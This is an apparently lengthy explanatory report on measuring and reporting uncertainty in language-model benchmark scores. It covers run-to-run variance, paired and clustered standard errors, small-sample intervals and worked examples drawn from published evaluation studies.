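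Averaging the variances and taking the square root at the end is safer than averaging the standard deviations, and gives 0.051 here. Standard deviations from only a few runs tend to be too low, and averaging them over many examples doesn't remove the error. Model D, for example, has a 50% chance of getting each question right. After two runs, half its questions have two equal marks, with a standard deviation of 0, and the other half have a 0 and a 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. These standard deviations average 0.35, but the true value is 0.50. The variances are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, and the square root of that is 0.50.

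### Why run averages look steadier than answers

The average over a whole run moves much less than the individual scores do, because gains on some examples offset losses on others. If chance affects each example independently, then:

standard deviation of run averages = √(average variance within an example / number of examples)

Model D has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of its average score across runs is √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. Nearly all its averages would fall between 0.47 and 0.53, so a paper could accurately describe its average as steady. Yet about 500 of its answers would change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

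Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, found a milder version of this gap. Their benchmark has 28 tasks in which a model writes commands or settings for particle-physics software. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for partial correctness and a separate pass or fail. To pass, an answer must get every critical detail right. They ran ten models five times each, with the same prompts and settings. They repeated calls that failed for technical reasons, such as a server error, but scored malformed answers like any others.

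The standard deviation of a model's average score across five runs was 0.0126, averaged over the ten models. Each average covers 28 tasks, so multiplying by √28 gives a typical spread within a task of about 0.07, which is still modest. Pass/fail results were less steady, with 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passing in some runs and failing in others. One wrong beam energy can turn a pass into a fail while barely changing the partial-credit score.

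The share of examples whose result ever changes grows with the number of runs. A model with a 95% chance of passing a task has a 23% chance of failing it at least once in five runs, and is almost certain to do so in 100. The expected share that differ between two runs stays the same however many runs are done. The number of tasks passed per run had an average standard deviation of 0.94. Squaring this and dividing by the 28 tasks gives an average variance of about 0.03 per task. Doubling that gives the share of tasks on which two runs of the same model would disagree, roughly 6%.

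Singh and Vempati also gave one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same request 100 times. Every answer failed, but not always in the same way. By the broader of their two counts, 58 had missing or wrong physics as well as faulty syntax or formatting, and the other 42 had only faulty syntax or formatting.

### Thirty runs of each system

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured run-to-run variation on a larger scale. The researchers tested 12 models with a plain prompt and 10 reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure built around a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or having it explore several partial solutions. The six tasks ranged from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets, with 50 to 109 examples each, and the researchers planned 30 runs of each combination. They did not fix the random seed. Most providers don't let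 users fix it, so the measured variation is what users would encounter.

On HotpotQA, a task whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy, ReAct, outscored its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs. If ties are rare, someone who ran each strategy once would pick the wrong one nearly a quarter of the time. Between the top two models, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the better one won 88% of head-to-head runs. If the run averages are also normally distributed with equal spreads, the gap between the two strategies is about one run-to-run standard deviation, and the gap between the two models is about 1.7.

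To test whether random word choice causes the variation between runs, Potatmitis and colleagues ran three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and task had no variation, because one strategy always wrote acceptable sonnets and another never did. Since scores can vary at temperature zero, Miller's calculations for that setting, which treat repeated answers as identical, are an idealisation. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the variation may come from how providers batch requests, from other features of the providers' systems, or from randomness in the strategies themselves, but they did not test these explanations.

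Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the average score of every strategy but left the run-to-run variation about the same. Asking models for more reasoning effort didn't reduce the variation either. Using a larger model from the same family reduced it, as did replacing the model's own judgement of its partial solutions with an exact check, which was possible on the arithmetic puzzles.

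### Why a small repeat effect does not mean stable answers

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of individual scores among its sources. They fitted the sources in a fixed order: the task and the system, the difficulty of each example, how each system did on each example, the repeat, and the number of tokens used. The repeat accounted for 1.2% of the variance for strategies and 0.6% for models, while 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models remained unexplained.

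The repeat effect measures how far a whole run's average lies above or below the system's usual average on a task, so a repeat effect of about 1% doesn't mean that rerunning the system changes only about 1% of its results. If one answer changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the run average stays the same and the repeat effect is zero. Model D, for example, answers each question correctly with probability 0.5. On 1,000 questions, the variance of its run averages is 0.00025, a thousandth of the total variance of 0.25, so its repeat effect would be 0.1%.

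Answers that change independently of each other add to the unexplained quarter of the variation. If the analysis gave each system its own average on each example, as its description implies, this unexplained part must come from differences between runs. The repeat and token use also vary between runs of the same example. Adding their shares to the unexplained share puts the variation within examples at about 32% of the total for strategies and 28% for models.

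These shares allow a rough estimate of how many marks would change in a rerun. Nearly all the marks are right or wrong, and they average about 0.29 for strategies and 0.50 for models, so the total variance is about 0.21 and 0.25 respectively. The variance within examples is then about 0.07 in both cases. The chance that two runs disagree is twice that variance, so a rerun would change roughly 13% or 14% of the marks.

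Some combinations were less stable, with a standard deviation of the run averages of 0.04 or more in 10 model-task pairs and 9 strategy-task pairs. On a task with 100 examples, a standard deviation of 0.04 corresponds to about 32 marks changing between two runs, if they change independently.

### One hundred runs of each question

A few runs per question can show how stable a model is on average, but not how stable it is on any one question. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked OpenAI models 41 data-science questions 100 times each. The questions come from university courses in Edinburgh and involve tasks such as drawing a chart or fitting a regression.

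Ni and colleagues gave each answer up to three points: one for completing the task, one for matching the reference result, and up to one for code that runs. They define a question's *instability* as the standard deviation of its scores over the 100 runs, normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. They treat anything above 0.3 as significant, and interpret values near 1 as meaning that fully correct and failed answers are about equally likely. For GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, instability reached 0.99 on medium-difficulty chart questions and 1.00 on hard questions about supervised learning, which includes regression. It was 0 on easy questions about preparing data.

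That interpretation fits if they divided by 1.5, the largest possible standard deviation for scores from 0 to 3, which occurs when half of a question's runs score 0 and half score 3. On the same assumption, the threshold of 0.3 is rather lenient. If a model always finishes with working code but gets the wrong result in one run out of four, three runs score 3 and one scores 2. The standard deviation is then 0.43 and the instability is 0.29, which is still below the threshold.

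The extreme values probably don't describe every question in their categories. The models got the numbers right in 92% of runs on one hard regression question that Ni and colleagues discuss in detail. The experiments date from March to June 2025, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that newer models are equally unstable.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

Stability also includes how little a score changes when a prompt is worded or formatted differently but keeps its meaning. Romanou and colleagues tested this on eight benchmarks by adding typos, padding such as extra quotation marks, and context, and by paraphrasing. A language-model judge checked samples of the altered prompts, and human annotators checked those most likely to have lost information. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the prompt still contained all the crucial information.

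For each model and benchmark, the results form a grid with one row per example and one column per version of the prompt. Each cell is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Romanou and colleagues apply the law of total variance to this grid and call the share of the variance within rows the *brittleness score*. This score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

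Because each version ran only once, the brittleness score also includes the effect of chance. If the wording had no effect on model D, its cells would still be a random mixture of 0s and 1s, its row averages would all be close to 0.50, and with many versions its brittleness score would be close to 100%. Running every version at least twice would separate the two effects. Differences between repeats of the same version would measure chance, and any further variation within the row would come from the wording. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which should reduce the effect of chance, but the *ReasonBENCH* experiments suggest that some may remain.

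The score also depends on which alterations the researchers include. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by an average of 0.4. A test with more kinds of typo and fewer paraphrases would probably make the same model look less stable.

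### Does a change in ROUGE mean a change in quality?

A summary's ROUGE score can change when only the wording has changed. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models to summarise 50 well-known books from memory, five times each, and compared the results with human-written summaries from the study-guide site SparkNotes. ROUGE-1 was around 0.5, and its error bars over the five attempts reached about 50% for some books. BERTScore, which compares meanings, hardly changed between attempts.

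The models may have told the same story in different words each time, in which case ROUGE-1 exaggerated their instability. But a steady BERTScore doesn't prove that the quality was steady. BERTScore was high and nearly the same for all six models, while language-model judges gave them averages from 5.9 to 7.9 out of 10.

Some summaries had almost identical ROUGE or BERTScore values but very different marks from the judges. DeepSeek-R1's summary of *The Man in the High Castle* drew on the television series instead of the novel, and one judge gave it 1 out of 10. Coronado-Blázquez found no significant correlation between the judges' marks and either metric. The judges were not fully reliable. Mistral-7B gave nearly everything a high mark, and Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged some summaries as copied from Wikipedia.

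Scores from different metrics also fall in different parts of their scales. A run-to-run spread of 0.01 is large if good and bad summaries differ by only 0.02 on BERTScore, while a spread of 0.05 is fairly small if they differ by 0.30 on ROUGE-1. Researchers should therefore compare the run-to-run spread with the difference in score between summaries that people judge good and bad.

*Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for testing the stability of summarisers. Three small models each summarised 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 Indian court cases, 100 times per document. BERTScore compares each summary with a reference, and AlignScore rates how well the summary's facts agree with the original document. The protocol also measures how similar a model's 100 summaries of a document are to one another, which requires no reference.

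Gemma 3's 100 summaries of one news article had a standard deviation of 0.017 on BERTScore and 0.29 on AlignScore. The facts in the summaries may have varied much more than their general meaning, or AlignScore may itself be erratic. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that AlignScore's behaviour needs further investigation.

The *stability coefficient* for a document is 1 minus the gap between the best and worst of its 100 scores. A model's coefficient is the lowest among its 32 documents. On AlignScore, all three models had coefficients of 0.01 or less for news, so each had at least one article whose summaries' scores ranged from almost 0 to almost 1.

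Coefficients from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable, because the gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of runs. For scores that follow a bell-shaped curve, the gap averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 5.0 with 100. A model whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 would typically get a coefficient of 0.88 with five runs and 0.75 with 100.

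### Dividing the spread by the mean

Some studies divide the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the *coefficient of variation*. This is useful for quantities such as weight, since a one-kilogram variation matters more for a cat than for a horse. For benchmark scores, it can make a weak model look less stable than a strong one when both are equally stable. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and a model with a 10% chance both have a standard deviation of 0.30 within each question, and a rerun changes 18% of the marks on average for either, but the coefficient of variation is 0.33 for the first model and 3.0 for the second.

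The AlignScore results for the same news article show how much the choice matters. The last column divides by the distance from a perfect score instead of by the mean, as if the metric counted faults instead of merits:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Divided by the mean | Divided by (1 − mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.479 | 0.292 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.333 | 0.235 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
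| Llama 3.2 | 0.121 | 0.190 | 1.57 | 0.22 |

Gemma looks the most stable of the three models if we divide each model's standard deviation by its mean score, and the least stable if we divide by the mean's distance from a perfect score, even though the summaries are the same. Bhatnagar and colleagues reasonably call Llama's small standard deviation deceptive, since at least half of its summaries scored below 0.01. But its high coefficient of variation is also misleading, because it makes a model that usually fails look unpredictable. Reporting the mean and the standard deviation separately avoids both problems.

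Potatmitis and colleagues saw the same distortion when they divided each run's deviation by the average score. They compared this measure with one that doesn't divide by the system's own average. The ratio of the two was about 100 for systems that scored below 0.05 on a task, and between about 1 and 3 for higher scores.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, gave models 36 long engineering tasks, such as making a slow program faster, with three attempts at each. They report that many of the weaker models vary substantially between attempts. Their results include each model's average score and the average of its best attempts, and the gap between the two is a rough measure of spread:

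| Model | Average of three attempts | Best of three attempts | Gap | Gap divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4-20 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 had about twice the standard deviation of Claude Opus 4.6 even before dividing by the average score, which supports what Xu and colleagues report. Grok-4-20's standard deviation was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and it looks less stable only after dividing by its lower average. Two models scored 0 on every attempt at the GPU programming tasks, so they had no spread and their coefficient of variation is undefined (0 divided by 0).

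Bhatnagar and colleagues also report a combined coefficient of variation across all summaries of all documents. It adds the variance within documents to the variance between document averages, so it reflects total spread, not just stability. Gemma and Llama have the same combined coefficient for BERTScore on news articles, 0.083, although their stability coefficients are 0.80 and 0.65.

### How many repeats are enough?

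Two runs of a benchmark are enough to estimate a model's average stability if the benchmark has many questions. If the mark changes between runs on 13% of 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of that figure is about 1 percentage point. Estimating the model's chance of getting a single question right takes far more runs. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of this estimate is 0.22 after five runs and 0.05 after 100.

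The standard deviation of the run averages also needs many runs, because each run supplies only one average. If the averages follow a bell-shaped curve, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is a multiple of the calculated one:

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 times | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 0.60 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.69 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.80 times | 1.3 times |

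Almeida and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.062 for GPT-5.2 from three runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.39. When the individual marks are available, calculating the variance within each example and using the square-root formula above gives a more precise estimate, provided that chance affects the examples independently.

If the aim is a precise benchmark average, Miller's rule gives the number of repeats. With n examples and K runs of each, the variance of the average is:

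(variance between examples + average variance within an example / K) / n

Miller's advice is to choose K so that the part it divides is much smaller than the variance between examples. In Miller's case, where the variances between and within examples are 1/12 and 1/6, the standard error on 1,000 questions falls as follows:

| Runs per question | Variance between, plus variance within divided by K | Standard error of the average |
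|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 0.009 |

Four runs halve the variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. The same limit applies to the *ReasonBENCH* intervals, which narrowed from about 5 percentage points with three runs to less than 2 with 30. Because these intervals describe reruns of the same examples, they leave out the uncertainty from having only 50 to 109 examples per task.

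The right number of runs per problem (K) differs between models. On the LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a variance of about 0.21 between problems and 0.04 within them, so averaging two runs reduces the within-problem variance to about a tenth of the between-problem variance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had about 0.16 between problems and 0.09 within them, so it would need about six runs to reach the same ratio. A researcher can estimate both variances from a pilot of two or three runs, then decide whether to spend the remaining budget on more runs or more examples.

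## Does a higher mean show that one model is better than another?

Only if the gap between the means is large compared with the gap's own standard error, which can be far smaller than the standard deviation printed beside either mean. Take model A from the first section, whose five summaries scored from 0.10 to 0.90, and a new model B (not the earlier one that scored 0.50 on everything) that summarises the same five documents:

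| Document | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.316 | 0.320 | 0.010 |

Model B scored higher than model A on every document, by nearly the same margin each time. A paper would report these results as 0.50 ± 0.32 and 0.55 ± 0.32. The two ranges, 0.18 to 0.82 and 0.23 to 0.87, overlap almost completely, so a reader might miss the consistent difference between the models. The standard deviations are large because some documents are much harder than others. Both models' scores come from the same documents, so that difficulty doesn't favour either of them.

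Overlapping standard deviations would also be uninformative if the models had summarised different documents, because a standard deviation doesn't shrink as examples are added. With 100,000 documents, the two ranges would overlap just as much, but each mean would have a standard error of about 0.001, so the gap of 0.05 would be far too large to be due to chance.

### Paired and unpaired standard errors

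If a reader has only the two means and their standard errors, the standard error of the gap is:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The squared standard errors add because chance affects each mean independently. Model A's standard error is 0.141 and model B's is 0.143, so the standard error of the gap is 0.20, four times the gap. With five scores per model, the textbook multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.41 to 0.51. This formula is also correct when the two models have answered different questions.

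When both models have answered the same questions, the *paired difference* on each example gives a better answer. The calculation treats the differences in the last column as a single list of scores:

paired standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √n

The standard error of the mean paired difference is 0.010 divided by √5, or 0.0045, about one forty-fifth of the unpaired standard error. The 95% interval runs from 0.038 to 0.062, well above zero. Without pairing, each model would need about 10,000 documents to reach the same precision.

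According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, it is "usually wrong" to infer from overlapping error bars that two models can't be separated. In the notes' example, one model has an error 0.1 lower than another's on each of 1,000 test cases. The ordering is then almost certain, even if each model's average error has a standard error of 0.5.

Five examples are too few to check the interval's assumption that the differences follow a bell-shaped curve. A test that uses only which model wins on each document doesn't need that assumption. But if the models were equally good, one or the other would win all five documents with a probability of 1/16, or about 6%, so even the most lopsided result possible would miss the usual 5% threshold.

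The five documents may also be unlike the ones a user cares about. If all five were news articles and model B scored 0.50 below model A on a contract, model A would lead by an average of 0.04 over the six documents. Each model ran only once, so a rerun might change the margins. A gain of 0.05 in ROUGE may also come from wording that is closer to the reference, with no improvement in the summary.

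### How correlation between the models shrinks the uncertainty

Pairing helps because two models tend to find the same examples hard. *Correlation*, written r, measures how closely their scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Miller gives a version of the paired formula that uses it:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0, this is the unpaired formula. Models A and B have a correlation of 0.9996, so the subtraction removes nearly everything. Real models are less alike. For two models with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same 1,000 examples, each mean has a standard error of 0.0095, and the standard error of the gap depends on the correlation as follows:

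| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap whose 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.0095 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Requiring the models' separate 95% intervals not to overlap would mean requiring a gap of 0.037, twice what is necessary at a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were negative, because one model did well on the examples where the other did badly, the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one, and the paired interval would be correct.

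Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on right-or-wrong benchmarks and found that the paired standard error of the gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's mean. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. When a paper reports only accuracies, the standard error of one model's mean can therefore serve as a rough estimate of the standard error of the gap. On 1,000 questions, two models that each get about half right need to be about 3 percentage points apart for the gap to reach two standard errors.

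Chance variation between runs lowers the correlation, because one model's lucky answers have nothing to do with the other's. Averaging several runs removes some of this noise, and it combines well with pairing. Wang works out the effect for typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when accuracy is about 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
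|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one run | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2% | 2–4% |

The same two steps made it possible to detect a difference between two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged each model's results over five consecutive saved versions from its training, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors. All three analyses used the same training runs.

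Researchers can use the same formula before an experiment to estimate how many examples it needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / gap²

In Miller's example, both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the aim is to detect a gap of 0.03. Each model's variance is 1/12, so the variance of the differences is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and the benchmark needs about 730 examples. Miller gets 969 by using a variance of 1/9, which doesn't follow from the paper's own formula. The paper's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible, though that may be too few, because right-or-wrong marks vary more than evenly spread scores. At 50% accuracy, with one run and a correlation of 0.5, detecting the same gap takes about 2,200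 questions.

### Questions that share a passage

All these formulas assume that the examples are independent. DROP breaks this assumption because it has about 16 questions on each passage. If a passage is confusing, a model may get most of the questions on it wrong.

*Clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences, allow for this. The calculation subtracts the overall mean from every score and adds up the results within each passage. It then squares these totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If scores within a passage are unrelated, highs and lows tend to cancel in each total, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they tend to be high or low together, the totals are larger and so is the standard error.

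Suppose a model answers 100 questions on 20 passages, five per passage, and gets all five right on half the passages and all five wrong on the others. The ordinary standard error is 0.050. Each passage's deviations from the mean score add up to +2.5 or −2.5, so the clustered standard error is √(20 × 6.25)/100, or 0.112, the same as for 20 independent questions.

Miller calculated both kinds for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

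| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can solve a problem in French can often solve it in German. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, another reading test, but gives a less precise average. DROP scores are token F1 out of 100. Two models tested separately on DROP would have to be 1.2 points apart to differ significantly by the ordinary standard error, and 3.7 points apart by the clustered one.

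For two models on the same questions, the researcher applies the clustered calculation to the paired differences. This may remove some of the effect of clustering, since a passage that is equally hard for both models doesn't affect the differences. Clustering still matters if one model tends to do better on particular passages. Wang's analysis leaves clustering out, so its rule of thumb is probably too optimistic for benchmarks like DROP.

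### Small test sets

Many newer benchmarks are small because expert questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. "CLT" stands for the *central limit theorem*, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell-shaped curve. The usual interval assumes that averages follow this curve.

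A simulation study tested the usual 95% interval on models whose true accuracy was known. It drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong marks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 sets in all. Even with 100 questions, the usual intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short.

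The usual interval fails most visibly when a model gets nearly everything right. Here are the results of three methods for a test of 20 questions:

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

The usual method gives an impossible upper limit in the first row and no uncertainty in the second. The *Wilson interval* avoids both faults by including every true accuracy for which the observed score would be a plausible result. The *Bayesian interval* starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the results, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution.

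Bowyer and colleagues recommend different methods for different tasks:

| What the researcher wants to estimate | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| One model's accuracy on independent questions | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
| One model's accuracy on grouped questions | Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy |
| The gap between two models tested separately | Bayesian interval for the difference |
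| The gap between two models on the same questions | Bayesian interval that allows for correlation |
| Classification F1 | Bayesian interval based on the counts of true and false positives and negatives |

The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than another. The software draws thousands of plausible accuracies for each model and counts how often the first model's accuracy is higher than the second's. If one model gets 18 of 20 questions right and another gets 15 right on a different set of 20, the probability that the first has the higher true accuracy is 88%. An ordinary confidence interval can't provide this probability, which many readers would want.

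The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, because the true accuracies came from the same even spread that the method assumes at the start. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with other spreads, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. The usual method's shortfall at 100 questions is fairly mild, equivalent to using a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96. Ignoring the passages in DROP caused a much larger error, even with 9,622 questions. The Wilson interval applies only to right-or-wrong marks. For a handful of ROUGE scores, the larger textbook multipliers used above for models A and B are a simpler remedy, though the same doubts about the bell-shaped curve apply.

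A standard deviation can also mislead by making a difference look established. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, from ICLR Blogposts, re-examines a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of the set with different names and numbers. They found that models' scores on the original problems were often more than one standard deviation from the average over the new versions, usually above it, and reported this pattern for 21 of 25 models. They suggested that the models might have seen the original problems in training.

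For one model, a gap of one standard deviation is weak evidence, since in a bell-shaped curve about a third of values lie at least that far from the centre. Llama-3-8B got 74 of the original 100 problems right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.65 to 0.82. Its scores on the new versions, from about 0.69 to 0.81, all fall inside that interval. The agreement among 21 models is stronger evidence, but they all answered the same 100 original problems, so anything that made those problems easier would have raised every model's score.

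The blog post suggests that scores may have fallen because models make more mistakes with larger numbers. In the study's sample template, the original problem involves 62 toys, while the new versions use totals from 100 to 500. For Phi-3.5-mini, the post estimates an 82.1% chance of getting all three sums right with the new numbers and 86.6% with numbers from smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9-point drop in the model's actual score. One template isn't enough to confirm the explanation, and the models may also have seen the original problems.

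### Questions, runs and people

The detective benchmark by Leelawat and Griffin has only 37 questions, taken from 11 cases, and compares models with five computer-science undergraduates. The main result is a percentile, the share of people whom the model would outscore if human scores followed a bell-shaped curve. A different set of questions, another run of the model or another five students would each change it. Leelawat and Griffin used the bootstrap to redraw each of the three in turn, and then all of them together:

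| What the bootstrap redrew | GPT-5: percentile and 95% interval | GPT-4.1: percentile and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 (93 to 100) | 53 (1 to 82) |
| Questions | 98 (90 to 100) | 53 (34 to 71) |
| Runs | 98 (96 to 98) | 53 (45 to 61) |
| All three | 98 (86 to 100) | 53 (0 to 91) |

Repeated runs contributed the least uncertainty for both models. Leelawat and Griffin describe the uncertainty from people and from questions as roughly equal, which is true of GPT-5. For GPT-4.1, the interval from redrawing the people is more than twice as wide as the interval from redrawing the questions. The data therefore give very little support for the phrase "average human level", since they are compatible with GPT-4.1 outscoring almost nobody or nine people in ten. Testing more students would narrow this range a great deal, while more runs of the model would barely change it.

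Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons with the students. GPT-5 averaged 2.10 points out of 3 and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.45. If each average has the total uncertainty of 0.17 that Leelawat and Griffin calculated for a single run, the unpaired standard error of the gap is 0.24. The 0.65-point gap is 2.7 times that. o3-pro's lead of 0.04 over GPT-5 is half the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08, so it could easily be due to chance.

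The 0.17 may be too small, because questions about the same case share a story. If a model's scores always rose and fell together within a case, the standard error from the choice of questions would be 0.89/√11, or about 0.27, instead of 0.15. The 0.17 is also the wrong threshold for comparing the study's three styles of prompt, though Leelawat and Griffin use it to dismiss small differences between them. It describes the uncertainty in one average on new questions, but the prompts were all tested on the same 37 questions, so a paired comparison would be more precise.

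### Is a benchmark a sample or the whole object of interest?

This report has so far treated the questions as a sample. Some researchers reject this for some benchmarks. In their view, only the questions in the benchmark matter, so the mean has no sampling error and varies only from run to run.

The best argument for the fixed-list view is that nobody draws benchmark questions at random. Experts write them, reviewers discard some, and the work stops when the money runs out. Miller himself describes the larger population of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The standard error then describes how scores would vary across random draws that never took place, whereas anyone can check a model's score on a published list. Wang accepts the fixed-list view when the goal is to answer the questions on the list itself, as with a driving test whose questions are all public or a famous open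 problem in mathematics.

On the other side, Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Neither model's answers ever change, so the run-to-run spread is zero and B leads on every rerun. But if both models are right on a random half of such questions, each model's score would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 to the next, and A could easily lead on another set. People choosing a model will give it questions that aren't in the benchmark, so a lead that depends on which questions the benchmark happened to include is useless to them.

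Supporters of the population view can also answer the objection that benchmark questions are not a random draw. Even then, we are still uncertain how the models would do on new questions, and that uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error, by an amount nobody has measured.

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy matches these two views, and NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. Its *New Report*, which summarizes that work, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The LeetCode results in the fifth section show how this can happen. Over five attempts at each of 99 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 86.7% and Gemini 3 Flash passed 81.2%, a gap of 5.5 points.

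| Question | What varies | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Would Gemini 3.1 Pro lead again on these 99 problems? | runs | 2.7 to 8.3 points |
| Would it lead on new problems of the same kind? | runs and problems | −0.8 to 11.8 points |

The second interval assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' pass rates on individual problems. At a correlation of 0.8, it would run from 0.9 to 10.1 points and exclude zero. The first question therefore has a clear answer, but the answer to the second depends on this correlation, which the published summaries don't include.

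Most benchmark papers draw conclusions about reasoning, coding or summarising in general, so their confidence intervals need to account for the choice of examples as well as run-to-run noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for building its intervals from run-to-run noise alone. Using the ordinary standard error to check whether a software update changed a model's score on a fixed internal test is the opposite mistake, and it can hide a real change.

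### The table that Miller recommends

Miller suggests that papers print two tables. The first gives each model's score with its standard error in parentheses, along with the number of questions and, if the questions come in groups, the number of groups. The figures below are for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on real benchmarks. MATH is a set of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Galleon | Dreadnought |
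|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | none | 65.5% (0.7%) | 63.0% (0.7%) |
| HumanEval | 164 | none | 83.6% (3.2%) | 86.7% (3.0%) |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 75.3% (1.6%) | 78.0% (1.5%) |

The second table compares the models directly:

| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | Model minus baseline | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Galleon | Dreadnought | +2.5% (0.7%) | +1.2% to +3.8% | 0.50 |
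| HumanEval | Galleon | Dreadnought | −3.1% (2.1%) | −7.2% to +1.0% | 0.64 |
| MGSM | Galleon | Dreadnought | −2.7% (1.7%) | −6.1% to +0.7% | 0.37 |

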